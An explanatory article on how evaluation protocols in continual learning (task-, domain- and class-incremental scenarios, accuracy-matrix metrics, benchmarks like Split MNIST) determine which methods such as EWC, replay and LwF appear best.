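# How the Choice of Evaluation Protocol Decides Which Continual Learning Methods Look Best

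## What a continual learning test measures and which methods it compares

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive in sequence and whose distribution changes over time, with limited or no access to earlier data. Ordinary training assumes that all the examples are available from the start and can be drawn in random order. Healthcare, robotics and self-driving cars rarely provide such a fixed dataset. The usual solution in industry is to periodically retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, despite the cost (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024).

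Researchers have proposed many methods that need fewer resources, and how good a method looks depends heavily on what the test requires it to do. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the best-known methods, to train a small network on pictures of handwritten digits, two digits at a time, until it had covered all ten. They tested it in two scenarios. In the task-incremental scenario, each test image came with a label for the pair it belonged to, so only two answers were possible, and the network averaged 99.06% accuracy. In the class-incremental scenario, the network had to choose among all ten digits, and it averaged 20.64%. Both figures are means over 20 runs with standard errors of about half a point or less, so luck does not explain the gap. A later rerun of the task-incremental experiment by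 van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gave 99.12%.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples with known answers, measures the error with a function called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such steps, the network's answers to these examples are closer to the known answers.

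Suppose the program now moves on to a second task, B, and no longer has the data from the first task, A. The loss on B does not measure performance on A, so training moves the weights towards values that suit B, including the weights on which A depended, and performance on A falls. This is catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that even a little training on new data wiped out most of what simple networks had learned before. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget much less under similar conditions. Hinton and others had speculated in 1986 that forgetting would be milder because the many small changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old ones, as van de Ven and colleagues recount in their 2024 chapter.

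The order of the data usually causes the forgetting, not a lack of room in the network. The same network learns both A and B if the program mixes their examples in one training run.

The problem persists in modern architectures. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 2 million weights on four small tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the next one began. They also found a case where capacity does matter, in which a model with 6 million weights, already trained on 100 billion tokens (word pieces), had so little capacity left that it could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English. In larger pretrained models the loss is often partial. *Low-Rank Adaptation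 Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of about 20 percentage points when all the weights of the language model BERT are trained on a series of language tasks. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models in turn and traced the forgetting mainly to the output weights for tokens that seldom appear in the new text.

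*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports one exception. Large pretrained models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions forgot little when they learned one task after another by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The same kind of model forgot heavily under supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to copy recorded actions. The amount of forgetting therefore depends partly on how the model is trained, even before any continual learning method is applied.

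### The accuracy matrix

A single score at the end of training hides most of this history. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, therefore test the model on every task each time it finishes one, and enter the results in a matrix R. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks, each a choice between two answers, so that guessing yields 0.50:

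| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

**Final average accuracy** is the mean of the bottom row. With T tasks,

ACC = (1/T) · Σ R(T, j), summed over all tasks j,

which here is (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.82. Most comparisons of methods rest on this number, and it can mislead. In a two-task test, a network that learns the second task perfectly and loses the first entirely averages 50%. So does a network that keeps the first and never learns the second.

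**Backward transfer** compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the model learned it:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to T − 1.

In the example, this is [(0.70 − 0.90) + (0.80 − 0.92)] / 2 = −0.16. A negative value means that later training reduced performance on earlier tasks, and a positive value means that it improved performance.

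*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines **forgetting** on a task as the best accuracy the model reached at any earlier stage minus its final accuracy. Accuracy on task 1 was 0.90 when the model first learned it, rose to 0.94 after task 2, and ended at 0.70, so forgetting is 0.94 − 0.70 = 0.24. Forgetting on task 2 is 0.12, and the average is 0.18. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the maximum because backward transfer does not count temporary gains like the one on task 1. When no earlier task ever improves on its first score, average forgetting equals backward transfer with the sign reversed.

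Final average accuracy equals the mean of the diagonal (the accuracy on each task right after training on it) plus (T − 1)/T times backward transfer. In the example, the diagonal averages 0.927, and 0.927 − (2/3) · 0.16 gives 0.82 again. A method can therefore raise its final average by forgetting less or by learning each new task better. Low forgetting alone is weak evidence that a method works well, because a network that never learned anything also forgets nothing.

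The cells above the diagonal hold scores on tasks the model has not yet trained on. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the cells next to the diagonal to calculate forward transfer, the average gain in score over an untrained network, which is 0.04 here. Definitions also vary between papers. In *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, Díaz-Rodríguez, Lomonaco and colleagues (2018) average backward transfer over every stage of training rather than measuring it only at the end. Their version includes the temporary gain on task 1 and would give a less negative figure than −0.16 for the same table.

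Every cell also depends on which answers the test allows. Chaudhry and colleagues specify that accuracy on task j can be measured by having the network choose either among the labels of task j or among all labels so far. The second option explains the figure of about 20%. With five pairs of digits and ten possible answers, a network that is perfect on the last pair and always wrong on the other four averages 20%.

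### Lower and upper targets

An accuracy of 82% may be excellent on hard data and poor on easy data, so researchers usually report two reference points beside it. The lower target is sequential training, in which the same network learns the tasks in order with no protection against forgetting. The upper target is joint training, in which the same network learns from the data of all tasks at once. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, joint training ran for the same total number of steps as sequential training, but each step drew its examples from all the tasks.

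Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) called these reference points bounds in *Three scenarios for continual learning*. "Target" is the safer word because a method can score outside the range. For example, a method that transfers useful knowledge between tasks may beat joint training.

Joint training also provides a baseline for measuring how poorly a method learns new tasks, which forgetting does not capture. Chaudhry and colleagues call this intransigence and define it as a jointly trained model's accuracy on the newest task minus the continual learner's. Stronger protection of old knowledge tends to lower forgetting but raise intransigence.

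### Five families of methods

Van de Ven and colleagues sorted the methods in their 2022 comparison into five families according to what each does about forgetting.

**Task-specific components** reserve parts of the network for particular tasks. The extreme version divides the available weights into a separate small network for each task, so training on a new task leaves the older networks unchanged and cannot cause forgetting. Context-dependent gating (XdG) keeps a single network but switches off a different random subset of its hidden units for each task, which reduces the overlap between tasks. Both methods must be given the task identity at test time, or infer it, to select the right part of the network. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that, because separate networks cannot forget, they are a fairer baseline to beat in task-incremental tests than plain sequential training. Other methods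 also commonly use a task-specific component in these tests, a separate set of output units (an output head) for each task.

**Parameter regularisation** keeps the whole network in use but makes some weights harder to change. EWC, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, is the standard example. Large networks can usually solve a task with many different settings of their weights, so a good solution for task B probably exists close to the solution already found for task A. EWC searches for it there. While the network trains on B, the program minimises

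loss on B + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − aᵢ)², summed over all weights i.

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, aᵢ is its value at the end of training on A, and Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance to A. The experimenter chooses λ, which sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights. If λ = 1 and two weights with importances 10 and 0.1 both move by 0.5, the first move adds 1.25 to the loss and the second adds 0.0125. Training on B will therefore mostly change the second weight. An equal penalty on every weight works badly because a penalty strong enough to preserve performance on A also prevents the network from learning B.

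The importances come from the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to each weight:

Fᵢ = the average over old inputs x of Σ p(y | x) · (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)², summed over possible answers y.

A weight's F is large if a small change in the weight would shift the probabilities a great deal. In Bayesian terms, the data from task A leave some uncertainty about the best weights. EWC approximates that uncertainty with a bell curve around the old values, narrow where F is large, and uses it as the starting belief for task B. The approximation treats each weight as independent of the others, which keeps the computation manageable.

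The original EWC paper did not spell out how to compute F, and van de Ven found several versions in use under the name "EWC". Some average over all possible answers, as in the formula, while others use only the correct answer. Two popular software libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use an even cruder version that sums the gradients over a batch of examples before squaring them. The best value of λ can differ by orders of magnitude between versions, so a value copied from another paper may make the method perform very poorly.

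A more basic weakness is that, when F uses only the correct answers, EWC protects a task less the better the network has learned it. The importance of an output weight contains the factor (p − 1)², where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. This factor is 0.01 at p = 0.9 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) presents this weakness as a new finding and proposes fixing it by reversing the sign of the network's output scores when computing the importances. Chaudhry and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that near-zero gradients at the end of training can make EWC's penalty negligible.

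Synaptic intelligence (SI), from *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017), uses a similar quadratic penalty but estimates each weight's importance differently. During training, it adds up how much each weight's movements lowered the loss, then divides that sum by the square of how far the weight moved. The penalty therefore strongly protects weights whose small movements greatly lowered the loss.

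**Functional regularisation** constrains the network's outputs rather than its weights. *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF; Li and Hoiem, 2016) first runs the old network on the new task's images and records its outputs for the old tasks. It then trains the network to predict the new labels while still reproducing the recorded outputs. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The recorded outputs are full sets of probabilities, which carry more information than a single best guess. LwF needs no stored data, but it constrains the old behaviour only on new images. If these look nothing like the old ones, matching the recorded outputs does little to guarantee that the network will still perform well on the old tasks. A related method, functional regularisation of the memorable past (FROMP), stores some old examples and constrains the outputs on those.

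**Replay** mixes examples of earlier tasks into current training, which approximates the interleaved training under which forgetting does not arise. Experience replay (ER) stores a limited number of real examples. In the 2022 comparison, ER could keep 100 images per class, and each training step combined equal numbers of new and stored images. The weight on the stored images grew with the number of tasks. On the fourth task, for example, the current task made up a quarter of the loss. When privacy rules or memory limits prevent storing real images, deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to imitate the earlier images, and a saved copy of the classifier labels the imitations. Language models can skip the second network because they already generate text. Marek and colleagues used samples from the model itself as replay data.

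It is not always clear which methods belong to this family. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues counts generative replay as functional regularisation because its labels come from an older copy of the network, as they do in LwF. Gradient episodic memory, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced together with their matrix, stores old examples but does not train on them directly. It uses them to detect any update that would raise the loss on an old task, and corrects that update's direction. The 2022 comparison lists a faster variant, A-GEM, under replay, while the 2024 chapter places the approach in a sixth family, for methods that change how the program minimises the loss.

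**Template-based classification** learns a description of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose description fits best. iCaRL uses a network to turn each stored image into a list of numbers called features, then describes each class by the average of its features. A new image goes to the class with the nearest average. iCaRL selects its stored images so that their average stays close to that of the whole class. It also replays them while the network trains, which makes it a hybrid of template-based classification and replay. The generative classifier trains a separate generative model for each class and assigns a new image to the class whose model gives it the highest estimated probability. Each model trains only on its own class, so classes are compared only at test time. Classification is slow because each image has to be evaluated under every model.

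### The three standard datasets

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from three small image benchmarks. Two use MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels.

Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Zenke and colleagues introduced it in 2017, pairing consecutive digits (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on) and giving each pair its own output head. In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2018) noted that most papers at the time kept separate heads, so on the first task the network only had to tell 0 from 1. A single-headed version removes that restriction by using one set of output units for all tasks. In their 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues drew the pairs at random for each run so that the results would not depend on a single grouping.

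Permuted MNIST includes all ten digits in every task, but each task applies its own random rearrangement of the pixels to every image. The rearranged images look like noise to a person. They are as hard as the originals for a fully connected network to learn, because its architecture ignores which pixels are neighbours. Each rearrangement still requires a different solution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used permuted MNIST in the first tests of EWC. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the same title and again found that EWC forgets less than plain training. Van de Ven and Tolias used ten such tasks and first padded the images to 32 by 32 pixels, so each rearrangement shuffled 1,024 positions.

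Split CIFAR-100 is a harder test built from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. The 2022 comparison divided the classes at random into ten tasks of ten. The network's early layers had been pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different classes, and were then frozen, so the test measured forgetting only in the later layers.

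The dataset determines few of these choices. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato split the same CIFAR-100 images into 20 tasks of five classes and showed the model each image once. The 2022 comparison trained the network on each task for 5,000 steps, each using 256 images from a pool of 5,000, so the network saw every training image about 256 times before the next task began.

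## How the protocols are defined

Split MNIST specifies which digits a network trains on and in what order, but not what the network must predict about a test image. Researchers have used the benchmark to pose at least three different prediction problems, each of which van de Ven and colleagues defined formally in their 2022 paper. They break every example into three parts: an input x, a label y that separates the classes within one task, and a label c that identifies the task. They call c the "context" label because other papers use the word "task" in several conflicting senses. X, Y and C are the sets of all possible inputs, within-task labels and task labels.

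### Three mappings

The scenarios differ in the function, or mapping, that the model has to learn:

| Scenario | Mapping | The model receives | The model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | X × C → Y | Image and task label | Within-task label |
| Domain-incremental | X → Y | Image | Within-task label |
| Class-incremental | X → C × Y | Image | Task label and within-task label |

In class-incremental learning, each pair (c, y) corresponds to exactly one class, so C × Y lists every class in the stream. Van de Ven and colleagues call this list the global label space, G. Most networks learn to map an image directly to a class in G, without identifying the task as a separate step.

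Suppose the digits come in consecutive pairs and the test image shows a 6. Its task label is 4, for the fourth pair, and its within-task label is "first". In the task-incremental test, the network receives the task label along with the image, so it only has to decide whether the digit is a 6 or a 7. In the domain-incremental test, it receives only the image and has to decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. In the class-incremental test, it also receives only the image but has to decide which of the ten digits it is. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy in the task-incremental and domain-incremental tests and 10% in the class-incremental test.

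The task- and domain-incremental versions offer the same number of possible answers but group the digits differently. In the domain-incremental version, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 must all activate the same output unit. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a 0 and a 2 therefore belong to the same class in one version and to different classes in another. With consecutive pairs, the grouping separates even digits from odd ones. If the experimenter draws the pairs at random, the network has to learn an arbitrary division.

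The supplement to the 2022 paper has a more natural example. A model first sees cats and chickens, then dogs and ducks. The task-incremental question is "cat or chicken?" or "dog or duck?", depending on which task the image comes from. The domain-incremental question is "mammal or bird?", and the class-incremental question is which of the four animals the picture shows. Classes with the same domain-incremental label, such as cats and dogs, look somewhat alike, so what the model learns about dogs may help it with cats. Two domain-incremental tests can therefore differ considerably in difficulty, depending on how similar the inputs that share a label are.

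Permuted MNIST also fits all three scenarios. In the first version, the network is told which permutation was applied and must identify the digit. In the second, it must identify the digit without being told the permutation. In the third, it must identify both the digit and the permutation. Van de Ven and Tolias consider the second version the most natural, but van de Ven and colleagues cite published examples of the other two. With ten permutations, the third version has 100 classes, because a 3 under one permutation counts as a different class from a 3 under another.

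Any of these tests can be classified by whether the task identity is available at test time and, if not, whether the model must infer it. The identity can be available without a supplied label. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues also counts cases where the situation makes the task obvious, as when a musician picks up a violin rather than sitting down at a piano, and cases where the inputs of different tasks are easy to tell apart. Including the latter makes the boundary less sharp than the formulas suggest, because what is easy to tell apart depends on the learner. A system could also identify the task first and then proceed as if it had received the label, but identifying the task requires a mapping from X to C, which is itself a class-incremental problem.

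### Output heads

Before these names became common, papers described a test by the network's output layer. Chaudhry and colleagues formalized the distinction between multi-head and single-head evaluation in 2018. A multi-head evaluation gives the model the task identity and limits its predictions to that task's labels, while a single-head evaluation withholds the task identity and allows any label seen so far. They add that if every task contained only one class, the task identity in a multi-head test would reveal the correct label.

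Multi-head evaluation in this sense matches task-incremental learning. Single-head evaluation covers two of the later scenarios, class-incremental and domain-incremental learning. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* used a class-incremental version of single-headed Split MNIST, in which the network chooses among ten digits. Van de Ven and Tolias then also ran a domain-incremental version, in which the network has a single head but always chooses between two answers. "Single-headed Split MNIST" can therefore refer to a test where guessing gives 10% accuracy or one where it gives 50%.

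A second difficulty is that heads are part of the network, while a scenario describes the conditions of the test. A model that knows the task can use that knowledge somewhere other than its output layer. Van de Ven and colleagues compared three settings on Permuted MNIST with ten permutations, running each five times. The first used separate heads, the second used a single head with XdG switching off 60% of the hidden units according to the task, and the third used a single head and no task identity. EWC averaged 94.83% with separate heads, 96.87% with gating and 94.30% without task identity. Plain sequential training averaged 79.29%, 90.55% and 78.88%. Separate heads added about half a point, and gating added far more. The gated network is both single-headed and task-incremental, a combination for which the older vocabulary has no term.

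The terms also don't specify when the restriction applies. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* notes that some experiments limit the possible answers only at test time, while others also train only the current task's head. *Task agnostic continual learning with Pairwise layer architecture* (2024) uses "multi-head" for a setup in which the network never receives a task label, but the loss and the scoring consider only the current task's possible answers. This is still task-incremental by the 2022 definitions, because the scoring uses the task identity to exclude eight of the ten digits.

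### A categorisation based on the data

*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) independently defines almost the same three categories, but on a different basis. It distinguishes them by what changes between an old task and a new one: the distribution of inputs P(X), the distribution of labels P(Y), or the label space, which is the set the labels come from.

| Category in Hsu and colleagues | Inputs P(X) | Labels P(Y) | Label space |
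|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental domain learning | Changes | Stays the same | Shared |
| Incremental class learning | Changes | Changes | Shared |
| Incremental task learning | Changes | Changes | Separate for each task |

In Split MNIST, suppose the network moves from the pair 0 and 1 to the pair 2 and 3. If the labels are "first" and "second", the pictures change but each label still covers about half of them, so only P(X) differs. If the labels are the digits themselves, 0 and 1 stop appearing and 2 and 3 start, so P(Y) changes too, although all four labels come from the same list of ten. In the task version, each pair has its own list, and the model needs the task identity to select the right one. The tasks can even have different kinds of output, as in Hsu and colleagues' example of a five-class classification task followed by one whose output is a single number.

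All three schemes separate task-incremental tests from the rest. The 2018 and 2022 categorisations also divide the remaining tests the same way, and classify every version of Split and Permuted MNIST identically. Hsu and colleagues describe their scheme as a more formal account of the categories that van de Ven and Tolias proposed.

The two definitions differ when the frequencies of the labels change but the labels themselves do not. For example, a program that sorts scans into "healthy" and "diseased" might move to a hospital where the disease is twice as common. The possible answers are the same and the program does not have to identify the hospital, so the problem is domain-incremental by the 2022 definition. In the scheme of Hsu and colleagues, P(X) and P(Y) both change while the label space stays shared, which matches incremental class learning. But they reserve that category for tasks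 with exclusive sets of classes, and here no class is new, so the case does not fit cleanly into any of their categories. This hardly matters on evenly balanced benchmarks, but it would come up often with data from real hospitals.

An advantage of comparing distributions is that it connects continual learning to older research on drift, the study of how data change after a model is in use. Drift researchers distinguish a change in the correct answer for a given input from a change in which inputs or labels appear. Van de Ven and colleagues link the first kind to task-incremental learning, since a model often has to be told that the right answer has changed. They link drift in the inputs alone to domain-incremental learning and drift in the labels to class-incremental learning.

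### What the learner knows during training

The three mappings specify what the model knows at test time, but not what it knows during training. In the main experiments of the 2022 paper, the training program had access to task identity in all three scenarios, including the two in which the model did not have it at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that readers usually take this access for granted in task- and class-incremental work, but they recommend that papers on domain-incremental work state it.

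It makes sense to treat the domain-incremental case differently because its labels are "first" and "second" throughout training, so only the images can show that the task has changed. In class-incremental training, the labels provide much of this information, since the first image labelled "2" shows that something new has begun.

Many methods need a signal during training when one task ends and the next begins. EWC calculates its parameter importances at that point. Hsu and colleagues note that SI has the same requirement, which they consider a serious handicap in practice, where nobody announces the end of a task. LwF also needs the signal so that it can copy the old network. These methods can run in a class-incremental test without task labels at test time, but they still rely on task boundaries throughout training.

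In the strict sense, task-agnostic evaluation gives the learner neither task identities nor task boundaries, even in training. Zeno, Golan and colleagues used the term this way in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (2018), and observed that the scenarios then in use all assumed known boundaries. Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars called much the same condition "task-free" in *Task-Free Continual Learning* (2018), which adapted a parameter regularisation method to streams with unknown boundaries. *LargeMonitor* (2026) still uses the strict definition, giving the learner no task identifiers in training or at test time and no warning of when or how the data will shift.

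Other papers use "task-agnostic" only to mean that task identity is absent at test time. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) uses the term "task-agnostic inference" and equates it, for classification, with class-incremental learning. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) gives "Task Agnostic" as another name for the class-incremental scenario, although its learner sees task labels throughout training. EWC on single-headed Split MNIST is task-agnostic in this loose sense but violates the strict definition at the end of every task. Van de Ven and colleagues list four meanings in their 2024 chapter: no task identity at test time, no task identity in training, no notice of task switches, and no discrete tasks.

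The following table sets out what each protocol supplies, with "task-agnostic" in its strict sense.

| Protocol | Task identity at test time | Task information in training | Question on Split MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Supplied | Usually supplied | "0 or 1?" |
| Domain-incremental | Withheld, not needed for the answer | Varies between papers | First or second digit of its pair? |
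| Class-incremental | Withheld, implied by the answer | Usually supplied | Which of the ten digits? |
| Task-agnostic | Withheld | No identities and no boundaries | Either the domain- or the class-incremental question |

Two related terms also cause confusion. "Task-based" means that the training data arrive one task at a time with clear boundaries. This is true of most class-incremental experiments, so the term is not a synonym for "task-incremental". "Online" usually means that the learner sees each example only once. *LargeMonitor* includes this condition in its definition of the task-free setting, but either can occur without the other. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) distinguishes online learning with a task label on each example from online learning without one. When a method does worse in an online task-free test than in an ordinary class-incremental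 one, the cause could be the missing boundaries, the single pass over the data, or both.

### Streams without sharp boundaries

In 2019, van de Ven and Tolias acknowledged that their scenarios "no longer apply" if one task changes gradually into the next. The 2022 paper removes this restriction by separating two things that ordinary Split MNIST combines.

The context set is the collection of distributions from which the data can come. For Split MNIST it has five members, D₁ to D₅, one for each pair of digits. The data stream is the sequence of experiences e₁, e₂, and so on that the learner receives. An experience is a batch of data that the learner can use freely until the next one arrives. Observation i of experience t comes from a mixture of contexts:

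eₜ[i] ~ Σ p(c, t, i) · D_c, summed over all contexts c,

where p(c, t, i) is the probability that this observation comes from context c. The context set describes what can change over time, and the probabilities describe how it changes. The 2024 chapter calls the full set of probabilities a schedule.

Standard Split MNIST is the special case with five experiences, each containing all the training data of one pair, so every probability is 0 or 1. The supplement to the 2022 paper describes a smoother version, with 10,000 experiences of 128 images each and no single step that marks a boundary between tasks. For the first 500 experiences, all the images come from the first pair. Over the next 1,000, the probability of the first pair falls steadily from 1 to 0 while that of the second rises from 0 to 1, so at experience 1,000 a batch contains on average 64 images from each. All the images then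 come from the second pair for 1,000 experiences, before the third gradually replaces it in the same way. Near the end, the first pair gradually replaces the fifth, so one task occurs twice.

The three mappings apply to this stream unchanged. At test time, the model can receive the pair and choose between its two digits, identify a digit as the first or second of an unknown pair, or choose among all ten digits. The definitions refer to the context set and do not depend on when the changes happen. Van de Ven and colleagues call this stream "task-free", but the name describes only the data. In their experiments on it, the learner still received task labels during training in the task- and class-incremental versions, but not in the domain-incremental version.

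The formalism also allows the context to have several dimensions, each with its own scenario. For example, digits can arrive pair by pair and also be rotated by varying amounts. If the digits are class-incremental and the rotation is domain-incremental, the model has to name one of ten digits at an unknown angle. If the digits are domain-incremental and the rotation is task-incremental, it is given the angle and decides whether the digit is odd or even. With three possible scenarios for each dimension, the same images can be used for nine tests. Rotation is also continuous, so the context set can contain every angle, in which case the sum in the formula becomes an integral.

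### Objections to the taxonomy

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Appraisal of Incremental Learning Methods* that the taxonomy does not draw a good conceptual distinction, because so many papers divide their data into "tasks" that almost any experiment could count as task-incremental. They prefer to distinguish experiments by whether the new data contain more instances of known classes, new classes, or both.

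This is a fair complaint about the name, and the 2022 paper switched to "context" because of the same ambiguity. But it is a weak complaint about the definitions, since it is usually clear whether the model knows the task at test time. The alternative also discards the information that matters most in Split MNIST, the best-known example. New digits keep arriving in both the multi-headed and the ten-way version, so Luo and colleagues would have to put both under class-incremental learning, even though EWC succeeds on the first and fails on the second. Their third category is useful for naming streams in which new classes and new examples of old ones arrive together.

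*Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) raises a harder problem. Its co-authors include van de Ven and Tuytelaars, who also co-wrote the 2022 taxonomy. In the paper's example, a robot pushes a closed box by applying force at a single point. The right push depends on how the weight is distributed inside, which the robot can learn only from how the box moves. The possible weight distributions form a continuum, so there is no natural list of tasks. Treating the problem as one task with many classes does not help, because someone would still have to divide the continuum into classes.

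The 2022 formalism can represent this case with a continuous context set, in which each context is a position of the centre of mass. The robot has to push correctly without being told that position or having to report it, so the problem is domain-incremental in the generalised sense. This answer is still mostly theoretical, since van de Ven and colleagues write in the 2024 chapter that, as far as they know, nobody has systematically explored continuous task sets.

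Most recently, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argued in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that the classical taxonomies leave out the "task cut", the way an experimenter divides a stream into tasks. The paper treats an experiment's result as a function of the stream, the cut, the learner's access to information such as task identity, and the learner itself. The scenario names mostly cover access to information.

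Korte and colleagues find published versions of Split CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task. In a task-incremental test, the model chooses only among the classes in the image's task, so guessing yields 50% accuracy with 2 classes per task and 2% with 50. In a class-incremental test, the model ends up choosing among all 100 classes, however they are split. The number of classes per task therefore changes the difficulty of the final choice only in the task-incremental test, and the name "task-incremental Split CIFAR-100" does not specify that number.

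Methods also depend on the cut into tasks in different ways. A multi-headed network uses it to select the active head. EWC and LwF change their training objective each time a task ends. In replay, the cut can determine which examples enter and leave the memory. Plain sequential training with a single head does not use it. Korte and colleagues infer that moving the boundaries should leave such a network's accuracy on each example unchanged but change its measured forgetting, because the rows and columns of the accuracy matrix correspond to tasks. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, did find that forgetting changed when they cut one record of network traffic into periods of 9, 30 or 44 days.

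The generalised version of the taxonomy partly addresses this. Specifying the context set and the probabilities also specifies how the data is divided into tasks, so two divisions of CIFAR-100 count as different problems within the same scenario. Papers that report only the scenario's name omit this information. However, the formalism does not determine how to choose the contexts. In Split MNIST, the experimenter defines the contexts and then generates the stream from them. Forty weeks of recorded network traffic are already a stream before anyone defines contexts, and the formula is compatible with contexts that last a day, a week or a season.

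## Why theory predicts that different protocols favour different methods

The three scenarios require different probabilities from the model. In a class-incremental test, the model must find both the task label c and the within-task label y of an image x. The chain rule of probability splits this into two factors:

P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) · P(y | x, c).

P(c | x) is task identification, and P(y | x, c) is within-task prediction. Suppose a network is shown a 6. It gives "6" a probability of 0.9 when choosing only between 6 and 7, but gives that pair a probability of only 0.3 among the five pairs. In the class-incremental test, its probability for the correct answer is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. In the task-incremental test, the supplied task label identifies the pair, so the probability is 0.9. A method that does not improve task identification is therefore not penalised for this in a task-incremental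 test, but may fail completely in a class-incremental one.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) turned this into a set of theorems in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*. They measure loss as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so the product becomes a sum. In the example, the loss is 1.20 for task identification and 0.11 for within-task prediction, which gives a class-incremental loss of 1.31. The total is low when both parts are low, and only then, because neither part can be negative. The theorems apply to any finished model, whether or not it identifies the task in a separate step, provided each image belongs to only one task.

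Kim and colleagues also connect task identification to out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising inputs unlike those in the training data. Imagine one detector per task, which estimates whether an image belongs to that task. A model that identifies tasks well yields detectors that are at least as good. In the other direction, if each of T detectors has a loss of at most δ, the task-identification loss is at most

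e^δ · T · (1 − e^−δ).

With δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.05 for five tasks and 0.20 for twenty, so the guarantee weakens as tasks accumulate.

To test the connection, Kim and colleagues applied a detection technique called ODIN, which adjusts a finished network's inputs and outputs without retraining it, to nine continual learning methods on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. For eight of the nine, detection quality and class-incremental accuracy rose or fell together, though most of the changes were small. They achieved a larger gain by retraining HAT, a method that protects each task's units with masks, using a stronger detection technique called CSI. Class-incremental accuracy rose from 41.1% to 63.3%, but task-incremental accuracy also rose, from 84.0% to 92.0%, so better task identification accounts for only part of the gain. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task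 Prediction* (2023) later argued that ordinary detectors are not the best choice here, because they ignore information that a class-incremental learner has about its other tasks.

### Classes that never appear together

Parameter regularisation protects within-task prediction. EWC preserves the weights that separate 0 from 1 while the network learns to separate 2 from 3, but no training step tests whether the network now classifies an old image of a 1 as a 2. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Each "image" is a pair of numbers. Each class has a pair of weights, and its score is the first number times the first weight plus the second number times the second weight. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

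The first task contains classes 0 and 1, with weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The second contains classes 2 and 3, with weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3). The old weights stay exactly as they were, which is the most that any regularisation penalty could achieve. The scores are:

| Image | Correct class | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
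| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

The model classifies every image correctly when it chooses only among the classes in that image's task. Lesort and colleagues point out that it assigns the first image to class 3 when it chooses among all four classes. It misclassifies the other three images too. Task-incremental accuracy is therefore 100% and class-incremental accuracy is zero, even though no old weight has changed.

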